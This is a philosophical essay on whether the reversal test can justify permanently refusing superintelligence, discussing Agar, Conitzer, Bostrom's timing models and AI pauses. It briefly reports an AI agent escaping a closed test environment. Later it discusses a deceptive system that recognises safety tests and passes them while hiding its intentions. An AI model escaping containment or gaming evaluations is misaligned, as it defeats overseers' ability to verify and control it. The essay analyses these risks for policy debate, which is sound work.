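If the status quo is the course of events, the obvious parameter is the speed of progress. The humanist then wants to decrease it, and the people who oppose a slowdown face the reversal test. Some of them think faster progress would be better, and they pass. Anyone who thinks progress should be neither slower nor faster has to explain why the present speed is best, which is the same burden the defender wanted to place on the humanist. The present speed depends on competition, investment and the supply of chips, and nobody chose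 it because it was good for humanity. There may still be an adequate explanation, such as the difficulty of enforcing a slowdown across many countries.

It is also unclear what it would mean for nobody to intervene. Bostrom and Ord's illustration is a chemical that contaminates a water supply and later disappears without anyone's help. AI doesn't improve without anyone's help. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. One could call the pause an intervention, or another decision in the normal course of AI development. And if every company stopped training new models, machine ability would stay roughly where it is, so the builders would be the ones intervening. A defender who uses the test therefore has to choose a baseline and apply it to both sides.

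### Wanting less than exists now

Some humanists would welcome less machine intelligence than there is today. They can agree that it would be bad for people to become less intelligent and still deny that less capable machines would make the world worse. If the parameter is machine ability, they pass the reversal test, much as Sandel does on parental control.

She still needs an argument that AI has gone too far, perhaps from its effects on schools or friendships, and she must actually want less of it. If she would give up companion chatbots but keep the systems that help doctors read scans, she wants less of one ability and at least as much of another, and should say so. If she would not give up any existing system, she is defending the present amount of AI after all.

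A more radical humanist might prefer no machine intelligence at all. This affects the argument from coincidence, because her ideal lies at the end of the scale. If every increase in machine ability makes the world worse, zero is the best value because nothing lies below it. Someone who held this view in 1900 would have been content with the status quo, but nobody could have asked her whether less machine intelligence would be better, because there was none.

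The same reply seems too easy when an ordinary humanist makes it about superintelligence. She could say that there are no superintelligences today, that she wants none, and that there cannot be fewer than none. But a superintelligence would be a very capable machine, and machine ability is already well above zero. By counting only what lies above some threshold, anyone could make almost any present state look like the end of a scale. For example, a driver who opposed raising a speed limit of 60 could say that the number of roads with higher limits was already zero.

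Aguirre does not need this manoeuvre, because he isn't defending the present level of machine ability. His caps allowed some increase and ruled out a much larger one, so he has not rejected change in both directions.

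## Can the test justify a very large increase?

Superintelligence would by definition be a very large increase in intelligence, and the reversal test works best on small changes. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test tends to give a less definite result when the proposed change is very large. It is hard to believe that a parameter's present value is a local optimum, but much easier to believe that one lies somewhere in a long range of other values.

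Bostrom and Ord attach the footnote to a discussion of what a huge increase in intelligence would do to one person. She might change so much that she became someone else, which could be bad for the person she had been. They answer that children also change profoundly as their minds grow, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks large changes are bad in themselves. But unlike parents, who know what adult life is like, nobody knows what life beside a superintelligence would be like.

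### A peak somewhere on the way

A made-up calculation shows how much the size of the change matters. Suppose that peaks lie at random along the scale of intelligence, with an average of 0.05 per unit, or one every 20 units. The probability that a stretch of length L contains at least one peak is then

P = 1 − exp(−0.05L)

A critic who says that a move of 0.1 units in either direction would make the world worse is claiming that a peak lies within a stretch of 0.2 units, which has a probability of about 1%. Another critic opposes an increase of 40 units and also thinks that a small decrease would be bad. Her view requires a peak somewhere in those 40 units, which has a probability of about 86%, so it doesn't depend on an unlikely coincidence.

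But even if value peaks somewhere along the way, the far end could be better or worse than the present. On the curve used earlier, V(x) = −(x − 7)², the world is at 4 and has a value of −9. An increase to 9 would overshoot the peak at 7 but still raise the value to −4. An increase past 10 would leave the world worse off than it is now, and at 12 the value would be −25. A critic of the large increase therefore has to argue that it would take the world past 10, which is harder than arguing that it would take the world past 7. The defender also needs further argument, because the slope at 4 gives no information about the value at 12.

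The defender might suggest that people stop at 7. That is good advice if they can recognise the peak when they reach it and can still stop. If AI systems were improving themselves by then, people might be able to choose only between a small increase and a very large one.

### More, but not far more

Aguirre's view is roughly that somewhat more machine intelligence would be good and far more would be bad. The reversal test has little force against this view, because someone who holds it is not defending the status quo. She does need a threshold, but it can be rough. A cook can know that a pinch of salt improves a soup and a cupful ruins it without knowing the exact gram at which the soup starts to get worse. But someone who asks governments to forbid something has to say approximately what they should forbid, and why the harm starts there.

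She should also check whether her threshold moves. Suppose she said in 2020 that machines should become slightly more capable, but no more, and says the same in 2026 about that year's much more capable machines. She passes the test both times because she accepts a small increase. But her limit has risen with the technology, and unless she can explain what changed her mind, she seems to be approving of whatever exists plus a little. A sound threshold needs a reason that doesn't depend on what engineers have built so far, and the limits of human ability are an obvious candidate.

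### Agar's line

The philosopher Nicholas Agar draws his line near those limits. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he supports moderate enhancement, which improves significant abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". He rejects radical enhancement, which improves them far beyond those levels. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021) reports that Agar had earlier used three people to mark the top of the human range: Albert Einstein for intellect, Usain Bolt for sprinting, and Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997, for long life.

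Agar accepts that the border between moderate and radical enhancement is vague. Blackford points out that people could argue about which side of it a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would fall on, but not about technology that let someone run like a cheetah. A vague border is still useful for judging cases far from it, and a superintelligence would be far beyond Einstein.

One of Agar's reasons for putting the line there concerns what people get from using their abilities. Davies explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that Agar evaluates enhancements by two ideals. Under the objective ideal, an enhancement is valuable to the extent that it improves performance at something worth doing. Under the anthropocentric ideal, its value also depends on the goods internal to an activity, which people get by doing it as humans do.

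One of Agar's examples is chess. The computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, had 700,000 games in memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement*. A player with the same power on a chip in her brain would win far more games. But Agar thinks she would miss the valuable experience Kasparov had of developing his talent over many years.

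Agar also expects radical enhancement to change what people care about. A woman whose intellect had grown enormously might find her old interests too simple to enjoy, including the ones she shared with her husband. Agar thinks that even if he had the same enhancement, their new interests would probably diverge. Davies doubts this, since a couple who both love Bach might well move on to more complex music together.

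Other reasons concern people who are not enhanced. Brennan's *Weak transhumanism* (2023) summarises Agar's worry that ordinary scientists would have to accept their enhanced colleagues' discoveries without understanding them. Sports fans might also lose interest in human feats once superhuman ones became common. Radically enhanced people might have a higher moral status than ordinary people and treat them much as people now treat animals in medical experiments.

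Most of this case is about the person who receives the enhancement, and building a superintelligence would not enhance anyone. A person would not outgrow her marriage because a machine had become more intelligent. Deep Blue is mildly reassuring, because people still enjoy learning chess and following human champions, although computers play far better. The worry about science applies best to superintelligence, because if a scientist cannot follow a proof or a theory, it makes little difference to her whether an enhanced colleague or a machine produced it. This worry also gives an independent reason for the threshold, since the trouble starts roughly where people can no longer understand the results, even with effort and help.

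The word "currently" in Agar's definition causes a different problem. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines an eighteenth-century Agar who foresees modern computers. This earlier Agar could have condemned computers on the same grounds, because they have extended human intellectual powers far beyond anything possible in his day. Agar might reply that a computer is a tool and does not change its user's own abilities. But a superintelligence would not change human abilities either, so a humanist who gave that reply could not use Agar's definition to object to superintelligence.

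Brennan uses the same weakness to get past the line. One generation could enhance itself moderately and keep its values and relationships intact. Once the new abilities had become normal, a later generation could add another moderate enhancement, and so on. Eventually people would be radically enhanced by present standards, though nobody would have gone through a radical change. Brennan requires each person's enhancements to be moderate compared with her own baseline, which doctors would measure no earlier than age two. Some enhancements would therefore have to come before birth or in early childhood. He admits that this will disappoint people who hoped to become superhuman themselves.

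If Brennan is right, Agar's arguments are about how abruptly people change, not how able they become. A humanist who relied on them might then have to accept a superintelligence that arrived slowly enough. But the humanist can accept Brennan's conclusion about people and still object to the machine. The people in Brennan's story improve together, each generation starting from where its parents stopped. If only machines improve, a slow arrival gives people time to get used to the gap but doesn't make it smaller.

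Blackford doubts that the limits of the species matter in the way Agar thinks. He argues that values vary too much, both between and within cultures, for all humans to share a rich set of them. Even if they did, those shared values might include a dislike of human limits, since people have long wanted to be healthier and live longer. This weakens Agar's claim to speak for everyone, but a humanist can still appeal to values that she and her readers happen to share. Blackford thinks Agar's argument would be stronger if it did this.

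### The poisoned water supply

A humanist can answer a question about one large increase by appealing to a threshold, but this answer may not work against a series of small increases. The double reversal test, Bostrom and Ord's stronger version of their test, can produce such a series.

The argument begins with a hypothetical disaster in which a hazardous chemical has got into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have recently developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should use it.

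Many years later, scientists find that the chemical is about to disappear. The population will gradually recover from the brain damage but keep the benefit of the therapy, and so become more intelligent than it was before the disaster. If people wanted to stay at their present level, they could pour poison into the water themselves. Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd. They argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also have been good to use the therapy on a healthy population, because the consequences would be equivalent.

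The general form of the test has four steps:

1. Someone thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall.
2. She imagines that a natural factor threatens to move the parameter in one direction, and considers whether it would be good to offset the change.
3. If so, she imagines that the natural factor is about to vanish, and considers whether it would be good to undo the offset.
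4. If not, there is a strong prima facie case for making the same intervention even if the natural factor had never appeared.

The test sets two kinds of attachment to the status quo against each other. Someone who wants to preserve the present level of intelligence should want to keep the poison, while someone who prefers not to intervene should let it disappear. The test also makes some replies harder to defend. In the simple version, a critic can say that smarter people would need new schools and laws, and that the change isn't worth the trouble. In the double version, the poison's disappearance would cause the same trouble, so a critic who still wouldn't keep the poison has already judged that the change is worth it.

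Bostrom and Ord consider the objection that enhancing a healthy population would set a different precedent and might lead to further enhancement. They answer in another footnote with an imagined series of disasters. In each, a neurotoxin threatens to lower intelligence, people offset the damage with a therapy, and the toxin later disappears. By the end, average ability is much higher than today. They ask at which point people should have left the damage untreated or preserved the toxin to stop the rise.

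Suppose average ability starts at 100 and each disaster would lower it by 5 units. After the first therapy and recovery, the average is 105. After twenty disasters, it is 200. Someone who approves of every step has approved of doubling human intelligence, though she never had to judge a change of more than 5 units. The repeated version therefore offers a way around an admitted limitation of the simple test, which is less definite about large changes.

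The step-by-step argument works only if she is right to approve every step. On the curve that peaks at 7, a population that started at 4 and rose by 1 unit each time would gain from the first three steps and lose from the fourth. If she could see the curve, she would want to stop at 7. Since she can't, she may go on approving because no single step seems big enough to do harm. But small steps can add up to a large difference, just as adding grains of sand one at a time eventually makes a heap, even though nobody can say which grain made it one.

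The poison also affects her answers. A person may refuse to put poison in drinking water because she thinks it is wrong to injure people, whatever level of intelligence would be best for society. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two situations may differ in ways that don't concern consequences, such as the distinction between doing and allowing. But it is hard to be sure that the horror of poisoning people has not influenced a judgment meant to be about consequences alone.

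In a long series, later decision-makers may also have different values from earlier ones. Agar's favourite illustration comes from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn humans into emotionless "pod people" who are content and have no wish to change back. Agar calls some transformations of this kind rationally irreversible. As Davies explains, Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become a pod person even if she knew she would later have reason to be glad of it.

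Davies gives the example of a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has reason to prevent this, even though she would be quite satisfied as a capitalist. So if people at the end of a long series of enhancements refused to go back, their refusal would be weak evidence that their ancestors were right to start the series. This argument doesn't depend on aliens or on values that all humans share.

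### Replacing a shrinking workforce

A machine version of the double reversal test needs a different disaster. Suppose a country's scientists produce 100 units of research a year. Then fewer young people enter the profession, and the workforce shrinks until it can produce only 60. Most people would probably approve if the government brought in AI systems to produce the missing 40, so that the country didn't lose treatments and inventions.

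A generation later, the workforce recovers. The country now produces 140 units, 100 from people and 40 from machines. Many people would oppose removing the AI to get back to 100, because patients would have to wait longer for cures. The defender argues that, if they are right, adding the AI would have been good even if the workforce had never shrunk.

This parallel works fairly well for the amount of research. The country ends with 140 units whether it added the AI in an emergency or in normal times, and a cure is equally useful either way. The machine version is better than the original in one respect, because switching off a machine injures nobody, assuming the machine has no interests of its own. People who refuse to do it are therefore more likely to be thinking about the consequences.

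But the therapy in the water supply example restores the same people to their previous level, while the AI restores only the total amount of research. When the AI fills the gap, the human share of research falls from 100% to 60%, and after the recovery it is still only about 71%. A humanist who cares about that share may therefore reject the AI at the start, or accept it as she would accept rationing in a war, as a loss worth bearing until the emergency ends. It would not be absurd for her to want to remove the AI afterwards.

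Removing the AI may also have become difficult by then, because young scientists might never have learned to work without it. That would be a good reason to keep the AI, but not a reason to have introduced it in a country whose scientists were doing well without it. And if the AI had taken lasting control, people could no longer remove it, so there would be no use in asking them the second question.

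The repeated version also has a problem, because it can lead to a large increase in research without superintelligence. Suppose the workforce shrank and recovered ten times, and the country added 40 units of AI research each time and kept them all. Machines would then produce 400 units and people 100, but the machines could be thousands of systems, each about as good as an ordinary scientist. To reach superintelligence, the country would at some point have to install a system whose work no human could follow, even though less capable systems could have filled the same gap. A humanist who had approved of all the earlier machines could refuse that one without contradicting herself.

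Steve Clarke noted in 2016 that no philosopher seemed to have applied the double reversal test in a published article or book. Critics had already written about it. In *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), Christian Weidemann accepted that the test is sometimes useful but argued that it can obscure the issue. He thought the practical question for many human enhancements might be how the transition costs compare with the benefits.

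The test can hide this question, as a numerical example shows. Suppose that the country would lose 15 units of value by installing the AI and 30 by going without it during the shortage, so installing it is worthwhile. After the recovery, the AI adds a benefit of 10 and removing it would save nothing, so the country should keep it. But a country that had never had a shortage would have lost 15 to gain 10, so it should not have installed the AI, even though the first country is right to keep its own.

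Bostrom and Ord claim that the judgment against undoing the first intervention already takes transition costs into account. That judgment includes the costs that come with the rise in intelligence, such as rewriting school curricula, but not what people paid during the emergency, because they can't get that back. The omission hardly matters for a cheap and safe gene therapy, but if an AI requires new data centres, new institutions and new careers for the people it displaces, the costs already paid could be most of the total.

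### The tribe and the ants

Bostrom and Ord also have a more direct argument for a large increase. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen modern technology, let alone literature, music, humour and the other pleasures that human minds make possible. Bostrom and Ord suggest that people today may be missing equally wonderful things. They conclude that uncertainty about the results of enhancement is a strong consideration in its favour, not a sufficient reason to oppose it.

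Clarke replies that the tribe could not have foreseen the harms either. He grants that cleverer members would probably have found ways to live longer, a clear benefit. But he cites evidence that people in pre-industrial groups who lead uncomplicated lives are at least as happy as people in modern industrial societies. He sees no good reason to think enhancement would have made the tribe happier. Bostrom and Ord could say that the tribe's biases would have prevented it from weighing benefits and harms fairly. Clarke thinks this would be speculative at best, because people have many biases, which pull in different directions.

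His reply greatly weakens the appeal to uncertainty. If the tribe can foresee neither the best nor the worst results, it needs some reason to expect the unseen benefits to outweigh the unseen harms. Modern readers feel sure that they do, but these readers are what the tribe would become, and they judge with tastes that the change produced. They might still be right, since many people who know both simple pleasures and poetry would not give up the poetry. But the tribe could not have made that judgment for itself.

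The story is also about enhancement, so the members of the tribe get to enjoy the music. It would be closer to the case of superintelligence if they stayed as they were and created a separate group of modern humans to help them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer examines a similar situation with a much larger gap between the two groups. He supposes that ants have aligned humans with their interests, so that humans do what the ants want as the ants themselves understand it. He assumes that this is technically possible and that the ants' brains stay roughly as they are, and he describes the results in seven short memoirs by imaginary humans.

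In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The anteaters eat some ants before the humans kill them. Nobody can explain this to the ants, who can't understand what an anteater farm is.

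The next three memoirs describe safer arrangements that also fail. In one, humans learn about infectious disease but keep doing only their old jobs. In another, they are allowed to give the ants information but not to intervene. In the fifth memoir, they are allowed to do only things an ant could recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

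In the sixth scenario, humans may do anything that leaves the ants' way of life untouched. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and volcanoes, while the ants remain on Earth and do not know what a planet is. In the last scenario, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and has some of them accelerated to nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaning, since an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant. If the council maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants rather than the ants' idea.

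Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory. His point is that a helper far beyond its masters' understanding would have options that they could not think of, and so could not sensibly ask for or forbid. The story does not show that the ants would have been better off without humans. In the sixth memoir, they are safer than any real ants have ever been, and an ant that cared only about its colony would have nothing to complain about. Conitzer explicitly takes no side on whether a superintelligence should serve people or be free.

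This would make it hard for people to judge a very large increase even after it had happened. The tribe could at least look back on the change afterwards, but the ants never reach a point where they could do the same. They might notice that fewer colonies were dying, but they could not tell whether they were living under a good arrangement or what a better one would have been.

How closely people's position would resemble the ants' depends on how much there is that no human could learn to understand. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence might understand every subject only about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still follow its reasons, with effort and help, and have a useful say in its decisions. He doubts that human minds are already near the limit, because humans appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible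 that language and culture let people go on learning indefinitely, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. He observes that quantum physics is still hard to understand intuitively a century after physicists developed it.

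## Does the danger justify "never" or only "not yet"?

A humanist who doubts that a superintelligence would be safe can answer the reversal test without claiming that the present amount of intelligence is a local optimum. She can agree that it is not ideal but say that trying to add far more could kill everyone. This answer may not justify never building a superintelligence, though, because a danger that people can reduce is only a reason to wait until they have reduced it.

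Bostrom and Ord identify risk as one of four grounds on which an opponent of human enhancement might try to meet the burden of proof. The others are evolution, transition costs, and the view that morality concerns only people who will exist anyway. They argued that none succeeds for human intelligence, but some of their answers work less well for machines.

### Evolution and transition costs

According to the argument from evolution, natural selection would have produced a higher or lower value of a trait if that had served our ancestors better. Bostrom and Ord give several reasons why this fails for intelligence. A taste for sugar was useful when calories were scarce, but it harms people who can always buy sweets. A larger brain once needed more food than people could spare, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans.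 Natural selection may also have failed to produce useful traits that required several mutations at once. And it favours whatever spreads genes, which may have included cruelty and cheating.

Natural selection never acted on the amount of machine intelligence, so a humanist would have to apply the evolutionary argument to people instead. She might say that human minds evolved among other human minds and may be badly suited to life beside something much cleverer. The sugar example even supports her, because it shows how a change in surroundings can make a useful trait harmful. A habit of deferring to whoever gives the best advice, for instance, might serve people poorly if a machine always gave it. But people already live in surroundings very unlike those they evolved in, and few would go back. A possible mismatch is a reason to look for problems, but it doesn't show that the present level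 of machine intelligence is best.

Transition costs made it reasonable to leave average height alone, and they might also justify the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system. A more intelligent population might likewise need new school curricula, tax codes and games. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would bear these costs once but keep the benefits permanently, and that schools often rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons anyway.

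The same reply has some force for superintelligence. If its arrival destroyed 500 units of value once and then added 20 a year, the gains would make up for the loss in 25 years. Superintelligence might also help people manage its arrival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the sceptical suggestion that people need to prepare only for the problem of alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the rest. But it could not prevent harm done before it existed, for instance in a race to build it, and somebody would already be directing it by the time it could advise on who should.

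Some of the losses that humanists fear would continue after the transition. If people lost their work and never found anything as satisfying, they would be worse off every year. Someone who expects this thinks the new state of affairs would be bad, so she needs to defend that judgment rather than an estimate of the harm done during the transition. Temporary losses are mostly a reason to go slowly, since a country can retrain its workers more easily over thirty years than over three.

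### The people alive now

Bostrom and Ord argue that we have reason to create cleverer people even on a person-affecting view, which considers only benefits to people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. Such a view gives no general reason to bring people with better lives into existence, but a more capable younger generation could care for existing people in old age and find cures for their diseases. Bostrom and Ord add that the reversal test applies to benefits for existing people too, since nearly everyone would think it foolish to eat lead paint and become slightly less intelligent.

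For superintelligence, a person-affecting view counts against the humanist, because the people alive now would die waiting for cures. Bostrom (2026), one of the inventors of the reversal test, estimates how much risk this could justify in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a dangerous operation. It might kill him immediately, but without it he will die fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

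His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

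(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also gives a year of life in the distant future the same value as next year. If people discount future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's medium rate, the limit drops to about 44%.

He then allows the launch to be delayed while researchers make it safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying in the meantime. Without discounting, the best delay is

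t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, set at 1/40 and 1/1400. If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. When it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, or 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year.

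In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the recommendation "never" appears only where safety research makes no progress. Without discounting, the initial risk must also be 99%, but with a 3% discount rate, 50% is enough. Given Bostrom's assumptions, this strongly supports "not yet" over "never". But if the risk starts at 99% and falls by only a thousandth of its current value each year, the recommended delay with a 3% discount rate is 825 years. That would amount to "never" for the people whose interests the model counts, because almost nobody now alive could expect to see the launch.

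Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from a pause before its full deployment. It assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. The model therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets stricter conditions for postponing a pause. Waiting can be worthwhile only if stronger models make safety research more productive and the lessons of earlier research would have lost their value as models advanced. Even then, the danger before the pause begins may outweigh the gain.

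Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds it irresponsible to leave them out, because policymakers may act on the results anyway. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence.

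Leaving out future people greatly affects how much risk seems acceptable. If extinction also counts as a loss because billions of later people would never live, the loss is far greater than the 40 years that each living person stands to lose, and the acceptable risk could be much lower. Even then, the danger may justify only "not yet", because future people would also benefit from a safe superintelligence, and a delay of fifty years would do them little harm.

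In a comment on the online version of the paper, Jan Kulveit raised an objection closer to the humanist's concerns. He said that a calculation in years of life leaves out other things people want, such as living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that most devices are already black boxes to most people, and that AI could provide better explanations and perhaps enhance human minds. This is fair for phones and refrigerators, but some people understand refrigerators and can explain them to the rest of us. If Conitzer's ant analogy holds, there might be no human who could explain a superintelligence.

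### Attempts that backfire

Few people would judge the danger by life expectancy alone, so it matters what the reversal test requires of someone who objects on grounds of risk. In the original wording, she has to explain why "our position cannot be improved" by changing the parameter. Clarke thinks this requirement is too demanding, because people can only attempt to change a parameter, not simply choose a new value for it, and attempts can backfire.

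Suppose a man owns an old watch that runs two minutes slow. He would not want it to run slower, and he would like it to keep perfect time, but he leaves it alone because opening the case would probably break it. He opposes changing its speed in either direction, even though he doesn't believe that two minutes slow is ideal. Clarke concludes that a defender of the status quo need not show that the present value is a local optimum.

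Bostrom and Ord partly accept this, since they let a critic appeal to costs or risk. Their formal statement of the test is therefore stricter than their discussion of it, and Clarke argues that the statement needs modifying. One possible revision is to ask the critic why trying to change the parameter would probably do harm.

This suits the owner of the watch, but taken literally it asks only which outcome is likelier and ignores how good or bad the outcomes are. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would add 100 units of value and a failed one would destroy 1,000. If the chance of failure is 20%, the expected value is

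0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1000 = −120

An improvement is four times as likely as a disaster, so a critic could not meet this burden, but she would still be right to oppose the attempt. The wording can also mislead in the other direction. A drug trial with a 60% chance of wasting 10 units and a 40% chance of gaining 1,000 is more likely to leave people worse off, yet it is clearly worth running.

Bostrom and Ord use the better rule, that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They also point out that enhancement might reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, and that the calculation should include this benefit. The modified test therefore needs only a small correction. It should require the critic to explain why attempts to change the parameter would do more harm than good in expectation.

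In the example, if researchers reduced the chance of failure from 20% to 2%, the expected value would become

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1000 = 78

The gains and losses balance when the chance of failure is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A critic who relies on this calculation should oppose the attempt while the risk is above that level and accept it once the risk is safely below it. If the risk can be lowered that far, her argument supports "not yet".

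The numbers are invented, and Clarke sees a problem when nobody has good estimates. If the critic's high estimate of the risk and the defender's low one both rest on intuition, each side can again accuse the other of bias, and neither can win the argument. Bostrom and Ord designed the test to settle such disputes, but it cannot settle one about how likely an attempt is to go wrong.

They might appeal to the double reversal test, which they say already takes risk into account, but it does so only in part. By the time the poison leaves the water supply, people have lived with the gene therapy for years and know that it has not led to disaster. When they decide whether to keep it, they therefore no longer face much of the risk they ran when they first used it. Even if they are right to keep the therapy, that does not show that they were right to start it.

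The stalemate over superintelligence may be temporary, because engineers can test machines in ways that nobody could test the effects of a cleverer population over a century. Until they have better evidence, neither side can show that it is right about the risk, so there is little basis for either launching a superintelligence or deciding never to build one.

### A risk that stays too high

A humanist who wants danger to justify "never" could argue that the risk will never fall to an acceptable level. If no amount of research could bring the chance of failure below 15% in the example, the expected value would never rise above −65. She could strengthen the argument by counting the loss of all future generations. If failure destroyed 100,000 units of value instead of 1,000, the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

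This conclusion would follow if the premise were true, but the premise is very ambitious because it covers designs nobody has thought of and research nobody has done. A particular company's inability to make its system safe this decade shows little about what people could do in three centuries. If the humanist counts future generations' losses, she also has to count what they would gain from success. If that gain also grew a hundredfold, the acceptable risk would go back to 1 in 11.

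A permanent refusal also has to be safe over the long run. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 0.1% chance each year of some other catastrophe that ends civilisation. Over ten years the total risk is about 1%, which is a small risk to accept for a much safer launch. Over a thousand years it is about 63%. The humanist could reply that people can reduce these dangers with Tool AI and better institutions, and she may be right, but she would then be relying on human ingenuity to make everything except superintelligence safe.

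### Safety that nobody can verify

She might argue instead that even if a superintelligence were safe, nobody could know it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay written in the days of GPT-4, argues that an AI might hide its intentions even from close examination. The essay therefore predicts that companies required to prove their systems safe might fail to do so for decades, or perhaps centuries. It opposes a long pause, so this is a warning about requiring such proof, but a humanist can accept the prediction and welcome the result.

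However, people do not usually demand proof. A patient has an operation because the surgeon thinks it will probably succeed, and in the example a convincing case that the risk was below 1 in 11 would be enough. Tests can provide some evidence that the risk is low. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe. If its risk stayed at 80%, it would pass five tests in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. Tests are much less useful for telling smaller risks apart. A system with a 20% risk would pass all five about a third of the time, and one with a 10% risk would pass 59% of the time.

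The humanist can object that a deceptive system would not behave like this. If it could recognise every test, it might pass them all and get the same results as a safe system. This is a serious problem, and it would be reckless to launch a superintelligence before solving it. But researchers might learn to read a system's intentions from its internal workings, without relying on its behaviour. To justify "never", the humanist needs a reason to think that every such method will fail. One reason might be that the machine's thinking would be entirely beyond human understanding. This is the most promising argument from danger to permanent refusal, but nobody has established that human understanding is limited in this way.

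### A step that people cannot take back

A society that waits can usually build a superintelligence later, but one that has built it may be unable to get rid of it. This gives people a reason to wait even when the odds are favourable. Suppose the chance of failure is equally likely to be zero or 10%, so the average is 5%. Launching now has an expected value of 45. If ten more years of research would reveal the true figure, people could launch in the safe case, gaining 100, and refuse in the dangerous case. The expected value of waiting would then be 50, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

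Waiting has extra value because people can act on what they learn. A society that had already decided never to launch could not use the research, even if it found that the risk was zero. Irreversibility therefore supports waiting only as long as people are learning enough to justify the delay. A critic could fairly add that earlier generations might have used the surgery analogy to justify risking everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that we are glad they didn't. But they had no good reason to expect success, and we would not have wanted them to ban medical research forever.

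The losses from waiting are irreversible too. About 62 million people die each year, and later cures will not help them. A humanist who stresses irreversible harm should count these deaths, even though a superintelligence might not have saved most of them and might have killed everyone else.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a strong case for "building the brakes", which means giving people the ability to slow AI development if they get better evidence that safety requires it. People can build that ability without deciding never to develop superintelligence.

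### Will a pause become permanent?

Some critics of a pause fear that a temporary moratorium on superintelligence would become a permanent ban, even if most of its supporters meant "not yet". *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites precedents for both outcomes. Scientists and governments soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. But a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty in 1963, and many bans on human cloning remain in force. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

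Bostrom explains how a temporary delay might become permanent without anyone intending it. Governments could keep postponing a superintelligence each time the launch date approached, like a swimmer beside cold water who keeps deciding to go in a little later. The people making the decision might also always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few more decades, and others would have replaced them by the time they were old.

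These are reasons to design a pause carefully. A company that uses its lead over competitors to do more safety work will have to end its pause when they catch up. Bostrom thinks a strictly enforced international ban is more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. Governments could set an expiry date or specify in advance what evidence would end the ban, although he warns that sensible safety criteria may be hard to write. Even a badly designed ban would be easier to reverse than a disastrous launch, since a later government could repeal it.

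Enforcing a very long ban might itself do lasting damage. According to the same essay on indefinite pauses, the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if governments made computer hardware many times more expensive, falling costs could cancel the increase within about ten years. The essay tentatively concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. This is a stronger objection to "never" than to "not yet", because a short pause could end before such measures became necessary. The difficulty of enforcement also makes an accidental permanent ban less likely, since any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich.

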